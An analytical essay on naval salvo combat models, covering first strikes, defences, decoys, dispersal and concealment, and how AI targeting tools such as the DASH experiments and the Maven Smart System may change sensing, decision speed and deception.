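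Wirtz explains the value of striking first through the square law, since each enemy ship put out of action improves the odds for later strikes. At Midway, the first effective strike helped more directly, by putting three Japanese carriers out of action before they could launch against the American fleet. Hughes's rule that each air wing disables one carrier is enough to reproduce the result. Three American wings disable three of the four Japanese carriers, the fourth disables one American carrier, and the two remaining American carriers then disable the fourth.

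### Explaining a battle and predicting one

The carrier studies all start from a known result. In a 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Lieutenant Thomas Beall tested simple combat equations on 14 battles from the two world wars, including gun battles, air attacks, and battles that combined guns with torpedoes. He used equations for continuous fire or for salvos, depending on the weapons, and concluded that they were "a fair representation of reality".

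Hughes stresses that Beall got this fit by using facts observed in each battle: which ships fought, when they opened and ceased fire, which targets they chose, how often they hit, and whether one side had been surprised. Hits were often much rarer than anyone would have expected. Hughes writes that without such facts no model, however complex, could have reproduced the battles, and that models have no power to predict them in advance.

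A planner therefore cannot use the model to predict whether a first strike will surprise the enemy, but can use it to identify a bad plan. Beall applied it to the battle of Savo Island in August 1942, when a Japanese force surprised Allied cruisers at night. Hughes reports that, according to the model, the Japanese would have had the advantage even without surprise, because the American plan was defective. He also thinks American commanders could have learned from the model that their cruisers' guns were no match for Japanese torpedoes in the night battles of that year.

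Another thesis from the school, by Lieutenant T. J. McKearney, collected data on 11 night battles in the Solomon Islands. The Japanese had trained before the war to fight at night with torpedo salvos, which gave them an advantage in the early battles. In 1943 the Americans learned to find the enemy first with radar and then fire torpedo salvos. Better scouting helped the Americans most once they had a weapon that could exploit it.

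Beall's battles ended with the Second World War, so Cares used a wargame to test the missile equations. For the thesis that set out his laws of salvo warfare, he simulated 275 battles in the Navy's NAVTAG game, with no human players. All the ships were of one class, and the battles ranged from one against one to three against two. In total, about 700 ships exchanged 1,900 missiles.

Hughes did not find the differences between the game and the equations startling. They had two main causes. The first was poor coordination. Ships fired at targets that others had already chosen, and some ships took many hits while others escaped. The equations do not account for this wasted fire. The second was overkill, which hurt the larger force.

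The NAVTAG battles were small, averaging about seven missiles and between two and three ships. They could show whether the equations matched a more detailed model, but not how well a large fleet coordinates its fire. A wargame's results also depend on its designers' assumptions. Hughes expected real combat to be considerably more chaotic than NAVTAG, so more fire would probably be wasted.

### An attack that worked without hitting anything

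The equations measure success only by the ships put out of action. Hughes gives the battle of Jutland in 1916 as a case where this measure fails. The German commander, Admiral Scheer, was in a dangerous position and ordered his torpedo boats to attack the British battleships. The torpedoes hit nothing, so the attack would have no value in the model. But the British commander saw the torpedoes' wakes and turned his battleships away, which allowed the German fleet to escape. Some historians think this decided the battle.

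The early American attacks at Midway may have had a similar effect. Aircraft from the island attacked the Japanese carriers four times that morning and scored no hits, but they kept the Japanese fighters busy, and one damaged bomber nearly crashed into the bridge of Nagumo's flagship. Wirtz describes him as rattled when he had to choose between attacking Midway again and attacking the American carriers. If the strikes delayed his decision, they helped the Americans hit first.

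Hughes regards such effects as common in land battles but exceptional at sea. They matter more for first strikes than his remark suggests, because an ineffective salvo can still give a fleet time to launch an effective one. It can also help a fleet that expects to be hit, by making the attacker turn away or hold fire.

### Missile attacks on ships

In his numerical tests, Armstrong uses a success rate of 68% for both attacking missiles and interceptors. The figure comes from an empirical study by Schulte, which Hughes describes in the second edition of *Fleet Tactics*. Using one rate keeps the examples simple, but a record of attacks gives little reason to expect interceptors to work equally often. A hit rate from past wars may also depend on how alert the targets were, which is a separate quantity in the salvo equations.

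In 1991 Richard Humphrey compared his rules about staying power, which he had drawn from Second World War damage, with losses since 1945. Hughes reports that they agreed rather well. In the Gulf War, modern patrol boats proved hard to sink with weapons launched from aircraft, a partial exception to the idea that small ships are fragile.

The Exocet attack on the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* during the 1982 Falklands War shows how much alertness matters. A single missile hit the ship, which later sank, and Armstrong uses the case to show how much damage one hit can do. A Royal Navy inquiry found that the ship had not been fully prepared for an attack, and her crew fired no decoys. Argentina needed scouting good enough to aim at her, but not a large salvo.

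Russia lost the cruiser *Moskva* in the Black Sea in April 2022. Ukraine said it had hit her with two Neptune missiles fired from the shore, while Russia blamed a fire and an ammunition explosion. If the Ukrainian account is right, the size of the salvo cannot explain the loss, since the cruiser carried dozens of long-range air-defence missiles. In the model's terms, this would mean that either her alertness was low or her real defensive power was far below its nominal value.

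From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen fired missiles and drones at American warships in the Red Sea, whose crews were expecting attacks. They hit none of these warships in 2023 or 2024, although they hit many merchant ships and sank some. Alert defences stopped the salvos, but the attacks do not show how the same ships would fare against a much larger one.

Wirtz writes that American commanders stayed within range of the launchers for political reasons, although it would have been better naval practice to leave if they could not stop the launches. By staying, they used up defensive missiles and lost aircraft to accidents and friendly fire.

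The salvo equations give a ship the same defensive power against every salvo unless the analyst accounts for its limited supply of interceptors. If Cowden's ships could stop six missiles in each salvo but had only enough interceptors to stop 12 in total, they could block two salvos of six but none of the missiles in a third. An attacker who cannot overwhelm an alert ship with one salvo may therefore still exhaust its defences if he can keep firing and the ship has to stay.

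## How a force can survive or spoil a first strike

To disarm fleet A with one salvo, fleet B needs (a1 + δa3)/(σβ) ships for each of A's. A can do little about B's missiles (β), but it can build tougher ships (a1), improve their defences (a3), keep its crews alert (δ) and make itself harder to find (σ). It can also add ships, each of which increases the number B needs by the same amount. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether A sees the strike coming.

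### Tougher ships and more of them

In his study of effective attacks, Armstrong compared three types of ship that each take six well-aimed missiles to disable when their crews are alert. The first stops five missiles and is disabled by one hit, the second stops three and is disabled by three, and the third stops one and is disabled by five. If a strike surprises the crews and they stop nothing, the attacker needs only one missile to disable the first ship, which relies on its defences, but five to disable the third, which relies on its hull.

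The two kinds of strength also call for different attacks. Armstrong found that, once chance is allowed for, an attacker facing strong defences should aim at fewer ships and give each a larger margin of extra missiles. An attacker facing tough hulls should spread fire more widely. This is because the first few missiles aimed at a well-defended ship achieve nothing, while every hit on a tough ship does some damage. A small strike is therefore more likely to leave some ships untouched in a well-defended fleet and many ships damaged in a tough one.

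Having more ships also helps a surprised fleet. A reader of Cowden's article asked what would happen if a navy put the same missiles into more, smaller ships, and Cowden left the calculation to him. Suppose the six 8,000-ton ships become twelve 4,000-ton ships, each with half the missiles and half the defences. The fleet still fires 48 missiles and stops 36. By the cube-root rule, however, each small ship can take 2.1 hits, which is more than half the 2.64 that a large ship can take. The fleet can therefore absorb 25 hits instead of 16, and an attacker who achieves complete surprise needs 59% more missiles.

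The gain from splitting a large ship into smaller ones depends on the rule used to estimate how many hits disable a ship. *An Analysis of Small Navy Tactics Using a Modified Hughes’ Salvo Model* (Tiah, 2007) uses a Brookings Institution rule in which one large warhead disables a ship up to 300 feet long, and every further 100 feet takes another. A 500-foot ship therefore takes three hits. Two ships of the same shape, each with half the displacement, would be about 397 feet long and take just under two hits each, so splitting the large ship raises the total number of hits needed by 31%. Neither rule includes the cost of the extra engines, radars and crews.

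### Defences that leak

Defences can stop far more missiles than a hull can absorb, but only if the crew uses them. In July 2006 a missile fired from the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit*. According to Tiah, the ship had both anti-missile missiles and electronic countermeasures, but her crew had not activated them because it was hard to tell enemy aircraft from the Israeli ones operating nearby. Leaving these defences off corresponds to δ = 0 in the equations.

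Even alert defences let some missiles through, but Hughes's equations leave out these *leakers*. Tiah, an analyst at Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, added them. Using rates from past missile attacks on ships, he assumed defenders stop 68% of the missiles they engage. Wissel's *Surface Combatant Readiness to Confront a Sea Control Navy* (2008) also allows for leakers, but gives the defenders a second shot if they have interceptors to spare.

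The table applies these assumptions to an attack by 48 well-aimed missiles on Cowden's six ships. The last two columns use Tiah's leak rate of 32%.

| Missiles each ship can engage | Ships lost if defences stop every missile they engage | Ships lost if 32% leak through | Ships lost if 32% leak through and spare interceptors get a second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.55 | 6 (all) | 6 (all) |
| 8 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
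| 11 | 0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

Under Hughes's equations, eight interceptions per ship give complete protection. With Tiah's leak rate, a fleet with the same defences loses almost all its ships, and extra interceptors help only if the crews have time to fire again. The amount of defence a fleet needs therefore depends on the attrition model, and the choice of model matters most when the fleet seems only just safe.

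Attacking missiles fail too. Tiah assumes that 90% launch properly and that 70% of those would hit an undefended ship, so only about 30 of the 48 would be well aimed. A fleet of six ships that can each engage six missiles would then lose 3.7 ships to the missiles that get through. In Hughes's equations, the same fleet would lose none, because it can stop 36 missiles.

Interceptors also take up space that a ship could use for attack missiles. Tiah imagines a Blue fleet of four modern frigates fighting 12 Orange corvettes. Each corvette fires four missiles, can engage two incoming missiles and is out of action after one hit. It takes 1.5 hits to put a frigate out of action. Each frigate can either carry eight attack missiles and engage six incoming missiles, or carry 12 and engage four.

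If both fleets stay together and exchange salvos, the frigates with stronger defences all go out of action and disable 54% of the corvettes. By Tiah's equations, the frigates with more attack missiles also all go out of action, but they disable every corvette. The extra interceptors are too few to save any frigate, and carrying them leaves Blue with too few attack missiles to disable every corvette.

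### Decoys

A decoy can be much cheaper than the ship it protects. In Cowden's battle, luring away one more missile per ship halves the losses, just as shooting down one more would. Cowden assumes that a decoy, like an interceptor, removes a fixed number of missiles. Wissel, then a US Navy lieutenant, assumes that a decoy attracts missiles as strongly as a ship does, so it removes a share of the incoming missiles.

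In Cowden's battle the two methods happen to give the same result, because six decoys among six ships would draw off half of the 12 missiles that get past the other defences. They differ against a larger salvo. If the enemy had ten missiles per ship instead of eight, 24 would get past the other defences. Removing six would leave 18, enough to disable the whole fleet, whereas removing half would leave 12, and the fleet would lose 4.55 ships. Decoys that work by dilution are therefore a better defence against a very large first strike.

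Wissel modelled the effect of decoys in a scenario with three American destroyers against six Chinese ones. The Chinese ships fire 48 missiles and the Americans can engage 24. Some of those 24 still get through, so he calculates that 38.4 missiles remain. With one decoy per destroyer, 19.2 of them continue towards the ships. With two decoys the number falls to 12.8, and with three to 9.6. The ships' guns and other short-range defences have to deal with the missiles that the decoys don't draw away. Wissel points out that decoys costing thousands of dollars could offset warships costing millions or billions.

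His figure of 38.4 is probably too high, because he applies the 30% leak rate to all 48 missiles, including those the defenders never engage. Applying it only to the 24 they engage gives 31.2 missiles, of which 7.8 would get past three decoys per ship.

The assumption that a missile cannot tell a decoy from a destroyer matters more. If each decoy were only half as likely as a ship to attract a missile, 15.4 of the 38.4 missiles would continue toward the destroyers instead of 9.6. Decoys, like interceptors, also depend on alertness, because the crew has to launch them in time. Wissel wanted every destroyer to keep small unmanned helicopters in the air to give early warning.

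### Splitting the fleet

A fleet that spreads out may lose only the part that the enemy finds. The US Navy has centred its plans on this idea under the name *distributed maritime operations*, in which separated ships combine their fire on one target. Cowden tested the idea by dividing fleet A into two groups of three ships while keeping fleet B's six ships together.

| What happens | A's ships lost, out of 6 | B's ships lost, out of 6 |
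|---|---|---|
| A stays together and both fleets launch | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| B catches one group of A alone | 3 | 0 |
| B catches one group alone, but fires only half its missiles in case the other is near | 2.27 | 0 |
| B sees one group, but both groups launch before B's missiles arrive | 3 | 4.55 |
| B sees one group and hits it before it launches, and the other group replies | 3 | 0 |

If three of A's ships meet B's whole fleet alone, they are destroyed without scoring a hit, as they were when they fired first. If A's other group attacks later, B also stops that group's 24 missiles, so A loses half its fleet and does no damage.

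Dispersal helps A in only one of these cases. B finds only one of A's groups and directs all its fire at it, but that group launches before it is hit, and the unseen group adds its missiles to the same strike. B's losses are the same as if A had stayed together, while A loses three ships instead of 4.55. Cowden credits this result to good scouting and to hiding half the fleet.

The last row is the most relevant to a first strike. If A had stayed together and B had struck first, A would have had the equivalent of 1.45 ships left. By splitting, it keeps three, but they have only 24 missiles between them, too few to damage B. Each ship would need more than 12 missiles for the group to score a single hit, and 16 to do the damage that the whole fleet does in an even exchange. A navy that disperses to keep the ability to strike back therefore has to arm each group heavily enough to get through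 the enemy's defences by itself.

If no group in a dispersed fleet can overwhelm the enemy's defences alone, the groups have to strike together, which is hard when they are far apart. Each group needs the target's position, course and speed, and their missiles have to arrive at the same time. If two salvos of 24 missiles arrive separately, and the enemy can replenish its short-range defences in between, it stops them both. Jamming, poor training or a bad distribution of weapons could all prevent the groups from coordinating. Cowden concludes that a dispersed fleet that cannot coordinate its fire loses in every scenario. The enemy can also disperse, and if both sides do it equally well, neither gains an advantage.

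Tiah is more favourable to dispersal, at least for a small navy with better scouting than its enemy. When his four frigates carry 12 missiles each, split into two pairs and surprise the Orange fleet, they disable all 12 corvettes and lose two frigates. He compares this with an exchange in which four frigates with eight missiles each stay together and disable 54% of the corvettes, but are all put out of action.

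This comparison changes three things at once. The earlier calculation showed that 12 missiles per frigate are enough to disable every corvette, even if Blue stays together and surprises nobody. The two surviving frigates are due to dispersal and surprise. Tiah, too, requires good communications, because the pairs have to deliver their missiles as one salvo.

### Making the attacker guess

Dispersal helps Cowden's fleet only when B fails to find one of the groups. Ships and launchers can also hide without leaving the area, so that the attacker knows roughly where they are but cannot aim at them. He then has to fire at the whole area. Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire*, divides that area into places, each as large as one missile can cover. If there are 60 such places, the *targeted area ratio* m is 1/60. If A has six ships among them, a tenth of the places contain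 a target (mA = 0.1), and nine-tenths of B's missiles fly towards empty water. A's losses become:

ΔA = (βB × mA − a3A) / a1

Here mA does the work that scouting effectiveness, σ, does in the usual equation. But mA also depends on how many ships are hiding. Dividing both sides by A shows the consequence:

ΔA/A = (mβB − a3) / a1

The number of A's ships no longer appears on the right-hand side. In the usual equation, a larger fleet loses a smaller fraction of its ships to a given salvo, but a larger hidden fleet loses the same fraction as a smaller one, because its extra ships fill places that would otherwise have been empty.

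To be sure of disarming A, B has to send enough missiles to every place where a ship could be. Suppose six of Cowden's ships are hiding among 60 places and each ship defends itself. If B surprises them completely, it needs about 158 missiles, compared with 16 if it knew where they were. If they are alert, it needs 518 instead of 52.

With fewer missiles, B should fire at only some of the places. Armstrong gives a rule for how many, which for B's 48 missiles against alert ships is five. The salvo would disable any ship in those five places, but on average they would hold only half a ship. If the ships were in the open, the same 48 missiles would disable 4.55 of them. If B spread the missiles over all 60 places, A would stop every missile.

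Concealment is especially valuable when the enemy is in the open, so the hidden side can still aim. In Armstrong's example, each Red ship fires six missiles, stops two and takes two hits to put out of action. Each Blue ship fires four, stops one and takes one hit to put out of action. When both sides can aim, Blue needs 1.73 ships to match each Red ship, according to the exchange ratio without its limits. If Blue hides among 20 places, so that only Blue can aim, it needs just 2.4 ships to match four of Red's, even though each Blue ship is weaker.

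This edge shrinks as the forces grow. Blue needs 3.75 ships to match five of Red's, and 5.4 to match six. Red's extra ships bring extra missiles, and the ships that Blue adds in response make the area more crowded, so more of those missiles find something to hit. With five ships on each side, Red's salvo would score 25 hits if it could aim and 2.5 if it could not, a tenth as many. (Armstrong prints 30%, but that leaves out the missiles Blue stops when Red fires blindly.)

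The result assumes that all the hidden ships share one area of fixed size. A force that can spread into new hiding places as it grows does not become more crowded, so it avoids this penalty.

The defender can lower the ratio with decoys, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, radio silence or ships designed to be hard to detect. If a warship has three convincing decoys, only one of the four apparent targets is real. The attacker can raise the ratio with better intelligence, or with missiles that search for their own targets once they arrive. Ships disabled by an earlier salvo but still afloat may also help the defender, because they look like targets. Armstrong suggests that the same equations could describe combat involving a submarine, whose crew often knows exactly where its enemies are while they know only roughly where the submarine is.

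### Hidden batteries on shore

In *A Littoral Combat Model for Land-Sea Missile Engagements*, Mahon (2007) modeled truck-mounted launchers and asked whether Admiral Nelson's warning that "A ship's a fool to fight a fort" still held. The launchers can neither stop a missile nor withstand a hit, so they survive only by being hard to find or by firing first. Mahon's work on them also gave Armstrong the idea of area fire.

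Mahon, a US Navy lieutenant, compared two battles. In one, four small warships face three launchers with two missiles each. In the other, six destroyers face eight launchers with four missiles each. The ships use guided missiles aimed at single launchers, missiles fired over an area, or guns. His exchange ratio is the fraction of the ships lost divided by the fraction of the launchers lost, so a ratio above 1 means the launchers are winning.

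| Battle and the ships' weapon | Ships fire first | Both fire together | Launchers fire first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small ships, aimed missiles | 0.09 | 1.05 | 2.39 |
| 4 small ships, area missiles | 0.44 | 1.40 | 3.18 |
| 4 small ships, guns | 0.79 | 1.75 | 3.98 |
| 6 destroyers, aimed missiles | 0.48 | 2.40 | 8.57 |
| 6 destroyers, area missiles | 1.08 | 3.00 | 10.71 |
| 6 destroyers, guns | 1.20 | 3.12 | 11.13 |

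Aimed missiles always do better than area fire, but the order of fire matters more. The destroyers win with aimed missiles if they fire first and lose badly if they fire second. With guns, each destroyer needs about 12 shells per salvo to break even if the destroyers fire first, and 122 if the launchers do. Concealment thus protects the launchers both by wasting the destroyers' fire and by making the launchers more likely to fire first.

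The inputs are Mahon's own estimates for invented battles, and one of them strongly favours the launchers. He assumes that the launchers are so well hidden that the ships can use only a tenth of their striking power (σ = 0.1), even with guided missiles. Small improvements in the ships' scouting would greatly reduce the launchers' advantage. If both sides fire together and σ rises to 0.2, the four small ships disable all three launchers in one salvo, instead of about half of them. The six destroyers draw level with the launchers when σ reaches 0.24.

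## What AI could add to sensing, decision speed and coordination

Software that combines data from many sensors might improve scouting enough for Mahon's destroyers to match the hidden launchers on shore. Military planners also hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up decisions, coordinate attacks and control large numbers of cheap weapons. Each of these would change a quantity in the salvo equations or one that helps determine which side hits first.

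| What AI might do for side B | Quantity it changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data from many sensors | B's scouting effectiveness (σ) and detection rate | σ cannot exceed 1, and missiles still take time to arrive |
| Choose targets and weapons faster | B's decision time | Cannot fall below zero |
| Coordinate launches | The share of B's striking power that arrives together | Cannot exceed the missiles B has |
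| Hide preparations for an attack | A's alertness (δ) | Cannot fall below zero |
| Control cheap weapons without human pilots | B's numbers | None in the equations, though money and factories set one in practice |
| Deceive A's sensors | A's scouting effectiveness and detection rate | Neither can fall below zero, but the force A needs grows without limit as σ approaches zero |

With Cowden's ships, B needs only about a sixth of the force if it has perfect scouting and complete surprise instead of half-effective scouting against an alert enemy, and more information beyond that point gives B no further advantage.

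Deception has no comparable limit. If A's decoys and false signals reduce B's σ from 0.5 to 0.1, B needs 10.8 ships for each of A's alert ships instead of 2.16. At 0.01, it needs 108. No real force can hide that well for long, but each further equal cut in σ increases the number of ships B needs by more than the last.

Better coordination could greatly help a fleet that wastes some of its fire. Suppose Cowden's six ships wasted 15% of their 48 missiles, as in Hughes's example of two ships that do the work of 1.7. About 41 missiles would be well aimed, the enemy would stop 36, and the rest would disable 1.8 ships. Software that eliminated the waste would raise the number of ships disabled to 4.55.

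### Experiments with planning software

The best published measurements are of decision time. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, held in July, crews chose the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six company teams and one military team watched crews do this unaided and then built software to help them. The organisers compared the speed, number and quality of decisions made by crews with and without the software.

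The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, and the department said it was as accurate as the human crews. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative to the group that ran the experiment, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software offered ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to offer three, but that some of the ten would not have worked. The software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He expected a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

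Checking can use up much of the time saved. If an officer needed two minutes for each of the ten options, reviewing them all would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to produce their three options. An officer who stopped at the first workable option would finish much sooner, so the gain depends on how often the software is right. The department reported that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

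The third experiment, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

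The organisers had made the test hard for people in several ways, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan for sea, space and cyberspace, under deliberate time pressure. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had converted all of that material into a form its software could use. The 48% therefore comes from people doing unfamiliar work under stress, and the 97% comes from the best tool, not the average one.

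Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a plan is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out. If the whole process took an hour, including 19 minutes of planning, it would still take 42 minutes after planning was cut to one minute.

Suppose, more generously, that planning takes up all of the decision time. If fleets A and B both need 19 minutes to decide and the other starting values in their race stay the same, B has a 40% chance of landing an unanswered strike. Cutting B's decision time to one minute raises that chance to 55%, but it falls back to 40% if A buys the same software.

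These experiments did not test whether AI can find an enemy. The crews in the second experiment started with an identified target. People and software in the third received the same briefing, and nobody was trying to falsify it.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage automatically, because US military drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) calls this condition "data rich and information poor". The current version, the Maven Smart System, is the US military's main system for finding targets and comes mainly from the software company Palantir. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as combining satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence about enemy forces, and proposing ways to strike the targets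 it finds. According to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), more than 100,000 personnel were using it in September 2026.

Maven's largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* gives a higher figure, more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, and reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours.

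*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. These totals cover everything the two countries struck with Maven's help. They do not separate targets that Maven found from those analysts already knew about, and they exclude proposals that officers rejected.

A missile may also hit the wrong target. The strikes killed children at a girls' school in the town of Minab, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports the doubts that followed about relying on AI. Software, an old map or a human analyst can cause such a mistake, so one strike is not enough to calculate an error rate for Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

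Independent evidence on accuracy comes from the early use of military AI in Somalia, a smaller war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the US introduced the technology, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The increase could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules, and the software has changed a great deal since.

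Even a published error rate would be easy to misread, because real targets are usually rare. Suppose 100 missile launchers are driving among 9,900 other vehicles. A system that recognises 90% of the launchers, and mistakes only 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, will propose 189 targets, of which only 90 are real. An attacker who struck the whole list would waste more than half the missiles and leave ten launchers untouched.

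The evidence that strikes have become faster is stronger than the evidence for how much faster. NDTV says that the time from finding a target to striking it fell from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* says it fell from days to minutes. The article also cites a Palantir executive, whose company has an obvious interest in the claim, as saying that US forces struck more than twice as much per day with far fewer analysts.

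The campaign opened with something like a salvo and then slowed to a pace closer to steady fire, which also suggests that preparation mattered as much as fast sensing. By a think-tank estimate that Newsmax quotes, it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, less than half the first day's total. Planners can spend months listing fixed targets and then strike them all at once, but later strikes have to find whatever has moved or survived.

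The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor reports, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. The salvo equations support this distinction, because whether a strike disarms an enemy depends on how many of the enemy's weapons still work afterwards, and a count of targets hit doesn't measure that.

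### When the enemy shapes the data

Expectations of near-perfect surveillance predate today's AI. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Edward Geist's 2023 book on AI and nuclear war, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, argues that computers repeatedly fall short of such hopes for reasons that faster machines will not remove. Lin (2025) sets out two of these reasons in a review with the same title.

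Information can be unreliable because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, but cannot get it from the same data without already knowing how far to trust that data.

In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects that forces will find it increasingly difficult to hide because AI can process large amounts of information. But he adds that this will make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable, so he and Geist disagree mainly about how well these measures will work.

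Suppose the enemy puts out 300 decoys in addition to its 100 launchers, and the system has a 90% chance of identifying each object as a launcher, whether it is real or a decoy.

| Ordinary vehicles the system mistakes for launchers | Decoys | Targets proposed | Share that are real launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | None | 100 | 90% |
| 1% | 300 | 459 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 370 | 24% |

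Making the software ten times better at ruling out ordinary traffic nearly doubles the share of its proposed targets that are real when there are no decoys, but helps very little when there are, because the remaining mistakes are decoys the enemy designed to fool it.

More observations might still separate launchers from decoys, and the rule for combining evidence shows when. Start with a contact that is three times as likely to be a decoy as a launcher, so the odds that it is real are 1 to 3. Each new observation multiplies those odds by a ratio:

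Ratio = chance of this reading from a launcher / chance of this reading from a decoy

If the odds that a contact is a launcher rather than a decoy start at 1 to 3, and a launcher is twice as likely as a decoy to produce a certain heat reading, one such reading raises the odds to 2 to 3. Five independent readings raise them to 32 to 3, or a 91% chance that the contact is a launcher. But if a decoy is just as likely to produce the reading, even a thousand readings leave the odds at 1 to 3.

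More data can even make the finder's estimate worse. War on the Rocks described in 2019 how a force might make its genuine radio traffic look fake so that the enemy would dismiss it. The finder would then take evidence of a launcher for evidence of a decoy, and each further reading would make him more confident of the wrong answer.

Extra data helps a finder if it records something the hider has not managed to imitate. A decoy that looks right to a camera may be too cold, too light or too still, or may lack the supply trucks that follow a real launcher. The hider has to get all of these right for as long as the enemy is watching, because the finder needs only one reliable difference. But the finder has to know that the difference is reliable, and may have seen few genuine examples from which to learn it.

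Lin points out that a state hiding its launchers and submarines has an advantage, because it knows them better than its enemy does and can test countermeasures against a simulated attack before using them. The enemy has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Geist concludes that AI would be most useful to the side trying to hide.

He calls the result a "fog of war machine", a system that plans deception automatically. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes it as a combination of AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, takes up the same idea. As ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises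 it, the software could direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might even reveal some real forces on purpose to add to the confusion.

Armed forces are already working on some ways to deceive an enemy's sensors and AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also learn to feed the AI false data and swamp it with noise. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes American electronic decoys that "raise the noise floor", so that a unit appears as a vague signal instead of a precise target. No published trial comparable to DASH measures how well automated deception works against automated search.

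Deception can help an attacker as well as the side that fears a first strike. In the starting case of the race, using deception to cut A's detection rate to a tenth would raise B's chance of an unanswered strike from 40% to 91%, while perfect sensors would raise it to 61%. Deception could also keep A's crews from expecting an attack, which lowers δ.

If both fleets cut each other's detection rates to a tenth, the first detection takes more than three hours on average instead of 20 minutes. But one side then lands an unanswered strike in 94% of battles, up from 53%, because the fleet that is found rarely finds its attacker before the missiles arrive. Better hiding therefore delays the first strike, but it protects the target only if it also misdirects the attacker's missiles by presenting several false fleets along with the real one.

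### Too many possible pictures

Geist's second reason is the amount of calculation required. If sensors report 40 contacts, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, more than a trillion. If the contacts are unrelated, a computer can judge them one at a time and ignore the combinations. Often, though, two tracks may belong to one vehicle, or a radio signal may have come from any of several places. Deciding about one contact then changes the likely answer for others, so the computer can't judge each one separately. Doubling the number of contacts to 80 multiplies the number of combinations by more than a trillion.

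ScienceBlog reports that RAND researchers call the problem NP-hard, a computer science term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. More sensors rule out some of the false pictures, but they also add reports that the computer has to reconcile. An attacker targeting mobile launchers needs the answer before the launchers drive away.

Lin accepts the mathematical result but sees two ways around it. It applies to the worst case, and the situations commanders face may be much easier. Software can also look for an answer that is close to the best one, which often takes far less computing. Both approaches depend on assumptions about the problem, and if those are wrong, the answer may be poor without anyone noticing.

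An enemy who understands the software can try to make those assumptions wrong, for example by placing decoys where they cause the most ambiguity. The enemy only needs to create a case that takes too long to solve, even if it isn't the worst possible one.

The value of an approximate answer depends on what the attacker wants. In Cowden's battle, a fleet that can use 90% of its striking power still disables 2.73 of its enemy's six ships, and if it strikes first, it can stop everything the remaining ships fire back. A fairly good picture is therefore enough to win that battle, but an attacker who cannot tolerate any retaliation must also deal with the targets missing from the picture.

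### Cheap weapons in large numbers

An attacker who cannot improve his information can fire more missiles instead. To hit six surprised ships hidden among 60 places, he needs about ten times as many missiles as he would if he knew where they were. If missiles cost a tenth as much, he could afford to strike every place. The defender could respond by spreading into more places, as long as hiding places and decoys remained cheaper than missiles.

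The RAND report argues that AI favours numbers over quality. In its example, as ScienceBlog describes it, 300 advanced fighters face 950 simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

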